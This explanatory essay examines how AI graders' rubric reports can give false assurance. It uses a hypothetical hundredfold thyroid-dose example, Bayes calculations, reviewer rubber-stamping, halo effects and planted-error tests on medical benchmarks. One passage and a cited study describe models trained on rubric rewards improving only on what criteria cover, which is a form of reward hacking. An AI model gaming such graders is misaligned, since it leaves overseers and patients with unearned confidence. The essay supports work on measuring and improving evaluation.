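# False assurance from structured reports produced by AI graders

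## What an AI grader's report says and how it can mislead

An AI grader is a language model that judges a piece of work, usually against a written list of criteria. A person may have produced the work, but often another language model did. It might be an answer to a medical question, a research summary or a piece of software. Expert human graders are still the standard for quality, and models are used mainly because experts are expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that in several cases a simple AI grader was at least as accurate as nonexpert human graders and took less than a thousandth of the time and money.

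An AI grader's report contains a pass or fail verdict on each criterion, often with a sentence or two of reasons, and a total score. A reviewer, either a person or a second AI system, should check the report before anyone acts on it. A neat table can give readers false assurance, which is more confidence than the evidence in the report justifies. This is most likely with an all-pass report, in which the grader has marked every criterion as passed.

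### From rubric to score

Grading starts with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Each criterion states one thing the work must do or avoid, and often has a weight for how much it matters. Sometimes experts write the rubric. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of about 5,000 health conversations, has a rubric for each conversation, and physicians wrote most of each rubric specifically for that conversation (Farrow, Li and colleagues, *When Rubrics Fail*, 2026). A HealthBench criterion is worth from −10 to 10 points, with negative values for things a good answer leaves out. The average rubric has between 11 and 12 criteria. In other projects, a language model writes the rubric as well.

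Next the grader works through the criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe open-source software that shows current practice fairly well. It puts each criterion to the model in a separate call, so that a strong showing on one point is less likely to colour the judgement of the next. The model has to return one of three verdicts, MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS, with a short explanation that cites text from the submission. CANNOT_ASSESS is for cases such as a missing attachment or garbled text, and the standard instructions tell the model to use it rarely. (Some criteria describe faults. On those lines MET means that the fault is present, so a pass is an UNMET.)

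The last step is arithmetic. Count MET as 1 and UNMET as 0. Then:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of the positive weights

The software raises negative results to 0. If a rubric has only penalties, the score instead starts at 1 and falls as the grader finds faults.

Rao and Callison-Burch include a demonstration rubric for explaining the causes and effects of the Industrial Revolution. Its weights are 30 for causes, 30 for effects, 12 for structure, 8 for Britain and −15 for errors, so the positive weights add up to 80. Suppose an answer gets UNMET on structure and MET on everything else, including errors, because it contains a wrong date. Its score is (30 + 30 + 0 + 8 − 15) ÷ 80, or about 0.66. Without the wrong date, it would be 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85.

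When the grader returns CANNOT_ASSESS on a criterion, the software by default leaves that criterion and its weight out of the score. If the grader had returned CANNOT_ASSESS on the structure of the answer with the correct date, the score would be 68 ÷ 68 = 1.00, the same as for an answer that passed every criterion. Users can choose a stricter setting that counts the criterion as failed, which would give the same answer 0.85. Reviewers can't tell from the total alone that a criterion wasn't assessed.

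Some procedures do not require a human check at the end. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, has a judge model score each result against a weighted rubric. The judge should come from a different model family than the model that produced the work, because models tend to favour output from their own family. The judge scores each result several times, and the record includes both the score and the spread. Human reviewers may add their own scores or replace the judge's, but the framework does not require them to.

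### Why people want a line for every criterion

Unlike a bare score of 0.85, a report that fails an answer on structure and gives a reason shows the writer what to fix and lets anyone who thinks the grade unfair point to the verdict that caused it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, goes further, arguing that outsiders should be able to verify scoring decisions without relying on the judge's reasoning.

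Separate lines also show where graders disagree, which a single overall score would hide. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade the output of AI research tools on 931 criteria. The two models disagreed on about 28% of verdicts where the criterion called for critical analysis, and on 14 to 15% where it called for listing items or going into depth.

The detail in a report doesn't make its grades more accurate, and readers shouldn't take it as a sign of accuracy. Dev and colleagues compared five grading methods on four sets of expert-graded work, using five language models. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than giving the model the whole rubric at once. They measured accuracy by distance from the experts' scores, so the result doesn't count against using separate lines to find and argue about mistakes.

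The explanations deserve similar caution. Rao and Callison-Burch call them after-the-fact rationalisations that cannot replace human review, and they warn that a clean score between 0 and 1 can produce overconfidence. Farrow and colleagues wrote a criterion for answers that leave out a critical step, and in early runs their grader marked this fault as present even where it had written in its reasoning that nothing was missing. This error penalised answers unfairly, but a mismatch between reasoning and verdict could presumably also produce an undeserved pass.

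### An illustration: a dose a hundred times too high

The following case is hypothetical, including the drug, the criteria and the points. It is modelled on an example in *When Rubrics Fail* in which a safe answer and one with a hundredfold dose error get indistinguishable scores.

A patient newly diagnosed with an underactive thyroid asks a chatbot how to take levothyroxine, the standard hormone replacement. The answer is clear, kind and sound in nearly every respect, but it tells the patient to take 5 milligrams a day. That is 100 times the intended dose of 50 micrograms, a common starting dose. An AI grader then judges the answer on twelve criteria.

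| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explains that the medicine replaces a missing hormone | 5 | Pass |
| Says to take it on an empty stomach, well before breakfast | 8 | Pass |
| Says to keep it four hours apart from calcium and iron | 7 | Pass |
| Says not to stop when symptoms improve | 6 | Pass |
| Says that a blood test should follow in six to eight weeks | 8 | Pass |
| Explains that improvement takes weeks | 4 | Pass |
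| Says what to do about a forgotten tablet | 4 | Pass |
| Names chest pain as a reason to seek urgent care | 9 | Pass |
| Asks about pregnancy, heart disease and other medicines | 6 | Pass |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Pass |
| Recommends a supplement in place of the medicine | −8 | Pass (fault absent) |
| Tells the patient to stop another prescribed medicine | −9 | Pass (fault absent) |

The positive points add up to 60, the answer earns all of them, and neither penalty applies, so the score is 60 ÷ 60 = 1.00. An otherwise identical answer with the correct dose would also get 1.00.

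### Three routes to false assurance

The wrong dose is an uncovered error, meaning a serious error that no criterion addresses. All twelve verdicts in the table are correct, but the answer could still put the patient in hospital. Even a perfect grader would return the same twelve passes. The problem is the rubric's coverage, which is the share of serious errors that at least one criterion would catch if the grader judged it correctly. This rubric is invented, but real ones have gaps too. When Farrow and colleagues planted dosage errors in answers to HealthBench questions, 72% of the affected questions had no question-specific criterion that dealt with the altered content.

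Another failure is the false pass, where the grader marks a criterion as met when the work doesn't meet it. Suppose the thyroid answer had said only to "be careful with supplements", without mentioning calcium, iron or four hours. A lenient grader might pass it. Autorubric's standard instructions allow a submission to satisfy a criterion by implication, which is sensible for paraphrases but risky for vague hints. The answer would deserve 53 ÷ 60, about 0.88, but the report would still show 1.00.

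How often graders make such mistakes depends on the model and the task. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their software on students' chemistry answers that people had already graded criterion by criterion. The AI grader, an inexpensive Google model called Gemini-3-Flash, agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. The disagreements include undeserved failures as well as false passes, and stronger models may well do better. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested numerous frontier models on criteria for research and coding tasks, and still found substantial noise in their verdicts. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements consistently helped, with diminishing returns.

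Adding the criterion "The answer contains no medical errors" would catch the wrong dose only if the grader recognized it from its own knowledge, because the rubric doesn't give the correct dose. Farrow and colleagues included a similar criterion in a general-purpose rubric of their own. If the grader misses the error, it gives the answer a false pass on this criterion. The reader is then arguably worse off than if no criterion had covered the error, because the table now includes an explicit assurance that the answer is free of errors.

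The last way a report can mislead is through rubber-stamping, in which a reviewer approves the report without examining the work it describes. A pharmacist with forty such reports to clear before lunch might see that the thyroid report has twelve passes and a score of 1.00, approve it, and open the next. A pharmacist who read the answer itself would very likely have noticed "5 milligrams". Rubber-stamping removes what may be the final chance to catch the error. It misleads even when the work is fine, because anyone who later sees the approval will assume that a pharmacist read the answer.

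### Automation bias

One reason reviewers rubber-stamp a grader's report is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking at the available evidence. The idea comes from research on aviation and other automated workplaces that long predates language models. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias isn't the only reason, since a reviewer who distrusts the grader may still sign because of a deadline.

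The research distinguishes two kinds of mistake, defined in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies. People make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. Medicine has borrowed both terms. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with medical students, counted accepting a false alert as a commission error and failing to detect a mistake in a prescription as an omission error.

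In the thyroid case, a pharmacist who overlooks the dose because the report didn't flag it makes an omission error. A pharmacist who accepts the false pass on calcium and iron makes something closer to a commission error, because they trust the grader's verdict over the text, where they could have read the vague sentence themselves. The match isn't exact, because in a classic commission error a person follows an aid's instruction to do something, whereas a pass is a statement that something is in order.

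This research also differs from AI grading in how easily people can check the automation. In Skitka's flight simulation, participants had gauges on the same screen as the automated aid and knew the gauges were always accurate, so they could check the aid at a glance. A reviewer of an AI grader's report has to open the answer, read it, and know or look up what a normal dose of levothyroxine is.

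## What a report with every criterion passed can establish

An all-pass report usually lowers the chance that the work contains a serious error. The size of the reduction depends mostly on the rubric's coverage, which the report doesn't give. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows this dependence. The figures in the calculations below are hypothetical and matter less than how the result changes when one of them does.

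### How much the risk falls

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 medical questions, and 200 of the answers (20%) contain a serious error. The rubric's coverage is 50%, so at least one criterion addresses the error in 100 of those 200 answers. The grader catches 90% of these covered errors. Of the 800 answers without a serious error, it passes 90% on every criterion and fails the rest on at least one, either for a minor fault or by mistake.

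| Kind of answer | Answers | All-pass reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious error, covered by a criterion | 100 | 10 |
| Serious error, not covered | 100 | 100 |
| No serious error | 800 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 830 |

Of the 830 answers with an all-pass report, 110 contain a serious error, which is about 13%. In symbols, let p be the share of answers with a serious error, c the coverage, d the grader's catch rate on covered errors and s the share of sound answers that pass everything. Then:

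P(error given all-pass) = p(1 − cd) ÷ [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)s]

With the figures above, this is (0.20 × 0.55) ÷ (0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.11 ÷ 0.83, or 0.13.

So the report has cut the risk of a serious error from 20% to 13%. A reader who assumes that the rubric covers every serious error sets c to 1 and gets 0.02 ÷ 0.74, about 3%. They expect roughly 22 serious errors among the 830 answers, a fifth of the real number, even though they are right about the grader's accuracy.

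A better grader would barely reduce the risk. Even if it caught every covered error, the 100 uncovered ones would still get through, and the risk after an all-pass report would be 100 ÷ 820, or about 12%. Raising coverage to 80% with the original grader would lower the risk to about 7%. Coverage can also be well below 50%. Farrow and colleagues' result on planted dosage errors suggests it is closer to 28% for question-specific criteria, which would put the risk at about 17%.

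The risk may be lower than 13%, because an answer with a serious error that the grader misses may have other faults that it catches. The calculation assumes that such an answer passes every other criterion. If half of the 110 answers with missed errors failed an unrelated criterion, the risk would be about 7%. Other faults seem more likely to accompany a serious error in the work of a careless human writer than in that of a chatbot that writes fluently whether or not it has the facts right.

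### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose that a reviewer reads all 1,000 answers without any report and catches 60% of the serious errors. The other 80 get through.

If the grader goes first and nobody uses an answer that failed a criterion, the reviewer sees only the 830 all-pass answers, with 110 serious errors among them. A reviewer who still catches 60% lets 44 through, a little over half the 80 that would get through with the reviewer alone. But a column of passes may make the reviewer read less carefully, and a reviewer who approves every answer without checking lets through all 110. The break-even point is where 110 × (1 − catch rate) = 80, which gives a catch rate of about 27%. Below that, the grader and the reviewer together let more errors through than the reviewer would alone.

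The break-even point depends heavily on how good the reviewer was to begin with.

| Catch rate without a report | Errors let through without a report | Catch rate needed with the report to do as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 120 | 0% |
| 60% | 80 | 27% |
| 80% | 40 | 64% |
| 90% | 20 | 82% |

Using the grader can't make a weak reviewer's results worse, because the grader alone catches more errors than the reviewer does. With an excellent reviewer, a small drop in attention is enough to let more errors through than if the reviewer worked alone, and organisations presumably assign their best reviewers to the work where errors matter most. At 80% coverage, only 56 errors remain in all-pass answers, so even a reviewer who approves all of those answers without checking them does better than the 60% reviewer working alone. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether real reviewers'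 catch rates fall this far.

The assumption about failed answers favors the grader, because in practice someone may override a failure or resubmit the answer until it passes. If the grader's mistakes vary at random from run to run, an answer with a covered error has a 10% chance of passing each time, and so a 27% chance of passing at least once if it is submitted three times unchanged.

It may also be wrong to assume that the reviewer catches the same share of the errors that remain. Rubric authors may write criteria for the obvious mistakes, which would leave the reviewer with the harder ones. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of covered errors and 40% of uncovered ones, which still averages 60% without a report. After grading, the same reviewer, no less careful than before, catches 8 of the 10 remaining covered errors and 40 of the 100 uncovered ones, or 44% overall. That lets 62 errors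 through, which is still fewer than the 80 missed without a report, but a smaller lapse in attention would now cancel the gain. The reviewer could also catch a larger share of what remains, since some uncovered errors, like the thyroid dose, are easy to spot.

### Many verdicts, one impression

Twelve passes amount to twelve separate confirmations only if the grader's mistakes on different criteria are independent. Suppose an error bears on three criteria, and the grader has a 70% chance of noticing it on each. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that the grader misses the error all three times is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If the grader bases all three verdicts on a single general impression of the answer, the chance is 30%, the same as with one criterion.

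How much this matters again depends on coverage. With full coverage and the other figures unchanged, an all-pass report leaves a risk of less than 1% in the independent case and about 8% in the other case. With 50% coverage, the risks are 12% and 15%, which are closer together because uncovered errors make up most of the risk in both cases.

In what psychologists call a halo effect, a rater's overall impression influences the ratings of particular qualities. AI graders show something like it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and told them not to mix the criteria. For most pairs of criteria, the scores had a rank correlation above 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Five scores that closely correlated carry little more information than one. Some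 of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality, since a stronger chatbot tends to write better answers in every respect. The graders, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are also old.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did more to separate halo from real differences in quality. Twelve LLMs scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies. Sunkavalli then used a statistical model to remove what the essay's overall quality and the grader's general harshness could explain. If a grader had judged each competency independently, the remaining variation in its scores should have been roughly uncorrelated across competencies. The mean correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across the twelve LLMs.

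In those runs, each model produced all five scores in one call. When six of the cheaper models scored each competency in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, though Sunkavalli had not preregistered this exploratory test. Human raters show halo too. On English essays scored for the same traits by models and trained people, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli regards that comparison as unresolved because the results varied considerably with the calculation method.

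A standard formula for averages can be used to estimate the effect of such correlations. If n measurements all correlate with one another at r, they are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Twelve verdicts would be equivalent to about 2.7 independent verdicts at a correlation of 0.31, and about 4.3 at 0.16. These estimates are rough because Sunkavalli measured graded scores, while a rubric report consists of passes and fails. Separate calls also reduce accuracy, as Dev and colleagues found.

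A second AI grader may provide little independent confirmation, because different graders often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasons. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, all on criteria with several ordered levels, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, where independent errors would have produced about 50%. More expensive models from the same three companies did so 95% of the time. Taking the median verdict of several graders never did significantly better than using the most accurate single grader.

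Part of this overlap may come from debatable cases, because the human raters disagreed about most of the items that more than one of them rated. The overlap also varies. On HealthBench's pass-or-fail criteria, the language models repeated 44% of a second classifier's confident errors, against an expected 25%. Agreement from a second grader is therefore some evidence that a grade is correct, but much weaker evidence than it would be if the two graders made errors independently.

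### Doubts about fixed criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that no preset list of criteria can fully capture the quality of complex, open-ended student work such as essays, field reports and clinical consultations. Published lists for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria. One collection drawn from such lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Any usable rubric therefore includes only a sample of the possible criteria, and some works will have important features that the rubric doesn't cover.

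Sadler thought adding criteria wouldn't solve the problem, because splitting a judgement into smaller and smaller parts loses the relations between them. Six criteria already form 15 pairs that might interact. For example, an answer might recommend 3 grams of paracetamol a day in tablets and another 3 grams in a cold remedy. Each amount is below the usual adult limit of 4 grams a day, so the answer would pass a criterion for each product, but the patient would take 6 grams. An author who foresaw this combination could write a criterion for it, but nobody can foresee every combination. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports a related argument about AI graders, that a list of criteria allows them to ignore everything not on it.

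Under Sadler's demanding test of coverage, a list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that falls short on some criterion, or a poor work that does well on all of them. The second case is the one that matters for an all-pass report, and the thyroid answer with the hundredfold dose is an example. Anyone can try this on a rubric by writing a bad answer that passes every line. If this is easy, coverage is low. Difficulty may mean that the rubric is good, or only that the person trying hasn't thought of the right mistake.

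Sadler also described teachers who form an overall view of an essay, find that the criterion scores don't add up to the grade they believe is right, and adjust the scores until they do. The finished table looks like the basis of the judgement, even though the judgement shaped the scores. This resembles the halo effect in AI graders, but Sadler's evidence came from earlier literature and conversations with academics, and he didn't count how often teachers do this.

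Sadler's argument has two limits that matter for AI reports. First, Sadler excluded tasks whose criteria cover everything that quality means, such as a technical design that has to work, run efficiently and cope with difficult cases. Some software comes close to this, and an all-pass report based on good tests of it could establish a great deal. Medical advice and legal memos are much further away. Second, Sadler's complaint that adding up points lets strengths make up for weaknesses is fair for high scores but doesn't apply to an all-pass report, which has no failures to make up for. In the thyroid rubric, an answer that never mentions chest pain as a reason to seek urgent care would still get a high score of 51 ÷ 60, or 0.85, but its report would show the failure.

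Michael Power's *The Audit Society* was concerned with institutions more than with individual judgements. Since the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America had spread from finance to medicine, the environment, teaching and many other fields. Power argued that such checking can become a ritual that reassures people whether or not it would have uncovered a problem. AI graders make the ritual easier, because an organisation that needs a record of checking can produce thousands of all-pass reports in an afternoon. One warning sign would be an organisation that knows its pass rate to a decimal place but has never tried to estimate how much its rubric covers.

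The thesis describes something that can happen to auditing, but it doesn't imply that auditing is worthless. Power (2019) says in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that accounting and auditing don't inherently subvert value and may enhance it. The reviewer calculation fits that view. With the same grader and rubric, the number of errors that get through falls from 80 to 44 if the reviewer is attentive, and rises to 110 if the reviewer has stopped reading.

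### The case for judging by parts

Strong evidence also supports breaking a judgement into parts and combining them by rule. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared trained professionals with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as academic success, and the formulas did better. Twenty-five years later Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, could find no study in which professional judgement had beaten the formula when both used the same codable information.

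The formulas didn't even need good weights. In one of Dawes's examples, the ratings of an admissions committee at the University of Oregon had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that the faculty later gave the students. A formula with statistically fitted weights, using test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college, managed 0.38. Giving the three measures equal weight produced 0.48. (The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students.)

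Dawes thought this was because people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors recorded particular features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival once a statistical formula combined them.

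This is a good argument for having a grader judge particular points and leaving the total to arithmetic, but a weaker one for trusting an all-pass report over a person who reads the answer. Dawes's comparisons gave the formula and the professional the same information. A pharmacist who reads the thyroid answer sees the dose, which is missing from the table and can't be recovered by any weighting of the twelve passes.

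Comparing answers is also different from approving one. Critics complained that Dawes measured success by correlation, which ignores how serious particular mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve picking the best from a set of options, and that correlation suits them because it reflects ranking. That seems right for admissions, and for using rubric scores to choose between two chatbots. But a reviewer who signs off a single answer needs to know whether that answer is safe, not how it ranks against others.

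Sunkavalli's twelve essay graders had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on those of one especially harsh model. Correcting that model's average against 100 human-scored essays reduced this share to 10%, but the share that passed only on the model's scores rose from 1% to 16%.

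Sadler denied that Meehl's results carry over to grading, because a student's essay has no later outcome that could show whether the grade was right. This is only partly true for an AI report, because some errors, such as a hundredfold overdose, are matters of fact, even if how well an answer explains something may be a matter of opinion. Experts can read a random sample of all-pass answers and count the serious errors. If they find 13 in 100, that is a direct estimate of the risk, and it doesn't depend on knowing the coverage or the grader's catch rate. The estimate will be too low if the experts miss some errors.

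### When the model knows more than the rubric's authors

Sadler's teachers and Dawes's professionals knew their subject well enough to recognise what mattered, but the people writing a rubric may not if the model's work draws on knowledge they lack.

Sometimes the only harm is that a good answer fails, as when a criterion reflects outdated treatment advice. That is a nuisance, but it doesn't produce false assurance. A mistake in the part of the answer that goes beyond the authors' knowledge is more serious. They can't write a specific criterion for an error they wouldn't recognise, so the criteria are likely to cover that part least. Sadler noticed that teachers sometimes discover a crucial criterion only when they meet a piece of work that calls for it. That safeguard disappears if the reviewer doesn't understand the work either. Dawes's method has the same gap, because a person has to choose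 what goes into the formula.

A more capable model should also make fewer errors, which lowers the risk. Suppose that only 5% of its answers contain a serious error, the rubric covers just 20% of those errors, and the grader is the same as before. An all-pass report then lowers the risk of a serious error only from 5% to about 4.6%, so the answers are safer than in the first example almost entirely because the model makes fewer errors. A reader who assumes full coverage would put the risk at about 0.6%, which is too low by a factor of eight, compared with a factor of five in the first example.

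One remedy is to have a model write the criteria. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) studies this for legal work, where a model infers possible criteria from a task's instructions and source documents and then selects a usable set. The paper finds that the result is limited by ranking the candidates rather than generating them, so a criterion that would have caught an error may be among the candidates and still not make the final list. The model writing the rubric may also have the same blind spots as the model it is meant to check. Rao and Callison-Burch's finding about shared mistakes makes this plausible, though they studied verdicts, not rubric writing.

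Training can make the problem worse. Rao and Callison-Burch note that developers use rubric scores as rewards when they train models. A model trained this way gets better at whatever the criteria cover. In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose that training removes all 100 covered errors but none of the uncovered ones. All-pass reports rise from 830 to 910, while the serious errors among them fall only from 110 to 100. The model has improved, since 10% of its answers now contain a serious error instead of 20%. But the share is 11% among answers with an all-pass report, so passing every criterion no longer identifies the safer answers.

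## Tests of graders on errors that no criterion catches

The calculations in the previous section used hypothetical figures for coverage and the grader's catch rate. Researchers can measure the combined effect of the two by planting a known error in an answer and grading the original and altered versions against the same rubric. If the score doesn't fall, either no criterion covers the error or the grader has given a false pass. These tests end with the grader's output and don't include a reviewer's decision on whether to approve the work.

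### Planting one error in an answer

Farrow and colleagues ran this test on three collections of medical questions with rubrics: HealthBench, HealthBench Professional (tasks from clinicians' own work) and LiveMedBench (real cases from online consultations). They drew up a list of 13 types of error from published accounts of chatbot mistakes and revised it after clinicians commented. The types include wrong doses, wrong numerical thresholds, drugs unsafe for the particular patient, invented studies, and "under-triage" (telling someone to wait when they need care).

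OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two other models decided which error types could apply to each answer, since one that mentions no medicine can't contain a wrong dose. Where they agreed, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrote the answer to include one such error and left the rest unchanged. A program limited the size of each edit, so that for a dosage error, the model could remove at most six tokens (words or parts of words) and add at most six. Another model then checked that the error was present, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read smoothly. The errors were planted without reference to the rubrics, so they were not chosen to target or avoid gaps in the criteria.

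Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs. Most disagreements concerned four types of error, such as invented citations and overconfidence, that add to an answer or change its tone without contradicting a medical fact. For the other nine types, 87% of reviews called the error consequential and reviewers agreed on 84% of pairs. The reviewers saw the changed words highlighted, so these results measure how serious the errors were but not how easily a pharmacist or doctor would have spotted them.

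### How often the score fell

The commonest result on all three benchmarks was a tie.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

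Paired AUROC, in the last column, summarises how well the score separates the two versions:

paired AUROC = share of pairs where the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

For HealthBench this is 0.311 + ½ × 0.577, or about 0.60. It would be 1 if the original always scored higher, and 0.5, which is chance level, if every pair tied or if wins and losses balanced.

Some of the wins are probably luck. Adding an error to an answer rarely makes it deserve a higher score, so the 11.2% of losses on HealthBench suggest a lot of noise in the verdicts. When Farrow and colleagues graded the same pairs again on another day, 13% of them changed outcome. If noise produces wins and losses equally often, about 11 of the 31 points of wins are noise too, and the error itself lowered the score in only roughly 20% of pairs. The same subtraction gives 9% for LiveMedBench and 3% for HealthBench Professional,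 whose rubrics have only about two criteria per question. By the formula from the previous section, a rubric and grader that together caught 20% of serious errors would lower the risk after an all-pass report only from 20% to about 17%, even if every sound answer passed every criterion.

Most of the original answers failed at least one criterion (o3's average HealthBench score was about 0.61), so this was not specifically a test of all-pass reports. But if an original answer passed every criterion, a tie means the altered one did too.

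These results came from the graders that the benchmarks normally use, GPT-4.1 for the first two and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional. Farrow and colleagues also tested newer models on a similar set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs. The original answer scored higher in 40% of pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% with GLM 5.2, compared with 31% with GPT-4.1. However, GLM 5.2 scored the altered answer higher in 17% of pairs. A majority vote of the three models reduced that to 6%, but the original still scored higher in only 34%.

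### Why wrong numbers escape

The original answer won most pairs for only three of the 13 error types: under-triage, treatment errors and missed contraindications (recommending something unsafe for the patient). The table compares these three with five other types on HealthBench. The last column gives the share of altered answers for which no question-specific criterion covered the altered content.

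| Error type | Reviews calling it consequential | Original scored higher | Tie | No relevant specific criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under-triage | 100% | 73% | 24% | 24% |
| Treatment error | 94% | 61% | 34% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 57% | 39% | 47% |
| Omitted step | 94% | 34% | 56% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 56% | 41% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% | 69% | 72% |
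| Invented evidence | 50% | 19% | 66% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 16% | 72% | 88% |

Every reviewer who saw a dosage or threshold error thought it could change the patient's care, though there were only 18 reviews of each type. These errors go uncaught because a criterion must include the correct number in advance to catch them. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that the answer should mention urgent care, but not every dose, interval and cut-off that a chatbot might include. One of the study's examples changes a blood pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85, which only a criterion about that target would specifically address. When GPT-4.1 split a sample of the altered answers into separate checkable claims, it found about 32 per answer, while a HealthBench rubric has 11 or 12 criteria.

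General criteria did little to fill this gap. HealthBench has 34 criteria that physicians agreed on in advance and that recur across questions. Verdicts on these shared criteria had an AUROC of 0.667 on treatment errors but were at chance on dosage and threshold errors. A grader can presumably recognise an unsuitable treatment from general medical knowledge more easily than a slightly wrong cut-off. Better graders may help with some numerical errors. Over the whole rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.630 on dosage errors, compared with 0.555 for GPT-4.1, but both stayed near 0.54 on threshold errors.

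A relevant criterion doesn't always catch the error either. Across all error types, 34% of the altered answers had at least one question-specific criterion about the altered content, yet verdicts on those criteria had an AUROC of only 0.609. One reason is that criteria were labelled relevant loosely. For a dosage error, a criterion counted if it mentioned the drug, even if it didn't give the dose, so probably fewer than 34% of the altered answers had a question-specific criterion that covered the error itself. False passes must also explain some of the low AUROC. Farrow and colleagues regard coverage as the main limit. That fits the results for threshold errors well but fits those for omissions less well, since 65% of omissions had a relevant criterion and the original answer still won only a third of pairs.

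Longer rubrics did not solve the problem. In the fifth of HealthBench questions with the fewest criteria, the original won 88% of the pairs that didn't tie, compared with 68% in the fifth with the most. Extra criteria reduced ties, but many of these criteria were unrelated to the planted error, so they broke ties in both directions and left the AUROC about the same.

The content of a rubric's criteria matters more than their number. Farrow and colleagues showed this with 490 pairs from MedHallu, an existing set of correct and false medical answers. With a generic rubric of 12 criteria, results depended heavily on the grader. On the hardest errors, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.641, while the much smaller Qwen3-14B had 0.397, meaning that it scored the false answer above the correct one more often than the reverse. The gap between graders narrowed with rubrics of about 29 criteria, most of which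 named specific facts. Removing those fact-checking criteria lowered the AUROC on the hardest errors from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised ties from 4% to 39%. The test favoured the detailed rubrics, because the model that wrote them had seen the source material behind the correct answers.

Reading a rubric may not reveal what it lacks. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, in some cases by deleting half of the criteria. After these deletions, the remaining criteria were rated about as essential, on average, as the full set. Asked to name the kind of damage or say there was none, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 57% of the time, and it recognised undamaged rubrics only 18% of the time.

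Tests with planted errors may overstate or understate how often graders miss natural ones. Natural errors may be easier to detect, because they can come with other mistakes that a criterion would catch. But they may be harder to detect if fluent models tend to make them where a grader has the same misconception. Graders missed planted errors more often in o3's long answers than in the shorter answers of weaker models, and length explained only part of the difference. Targeted criteria and checks against outside sources caught some of the missed errors but also produced false alarms.

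### How often a single verdict is wrong

Planted errors mostly expose gaps in the rubric. To measure false passes, researchers compare the grader's verdict on each criterion with a more reliable verdict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) does this for answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. It uses the majority verdict of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as the more reliable one.

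| Grader | Agreement, medicine | False passes, medicine | False fails, medicine | Agreement, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% |

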